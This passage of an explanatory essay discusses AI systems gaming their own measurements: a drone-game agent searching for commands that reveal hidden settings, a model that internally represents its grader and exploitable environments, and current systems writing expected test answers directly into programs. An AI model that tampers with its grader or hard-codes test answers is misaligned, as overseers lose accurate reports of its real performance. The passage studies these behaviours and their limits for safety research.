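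Where the environment allows it, the same abilities help a system act on the measurement itself. For example, one agent in an early version of the drone game often searched for commands that revealed the hidden settings. The world-model theorems also support this, since an agent that does well under enough interventions must have learned what its payoff depends on, including any record that affects it. Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are not. They also report that editing its activations to suppress its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

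However, a poor causal model would not do much to protect against tampering. Agents restored synthetic organisms without diagnosing them correctly, and an agent could similarly find an action that raises its score without understanding why it works. Keeping systems ignorant of causes would therefore not prevent tampering, and it would leave them prone to pursuing things that correlate with their goal but don't bring it about.

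These small tests are better evidence for the mechanisms than for how large their effects will be. Tien and colleagues' robot experiments show that optimising a reward model can give bad results even when the model is 98% accurate, and this could also happen with a larger reward model. But the robots' success rates cannot be used to estimate how often it happens in language models, whose reward models learn from people's actual choices. The o3 stages had no safety training, so they do not show how a released model would behave. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training might teach a reward-seeking model only what earns reward in particular settings, but their experiments did not test this.

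Some manipulation of proxies that was hypothetical a few years ago now happens. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left deliberate manipulation of the proxy out of its results because its models were not capable enough. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* now describes current systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. It describes the motivations behind these actions as still somewhat incoherent, and its own account of how they might lead to humans losing control as speculative.
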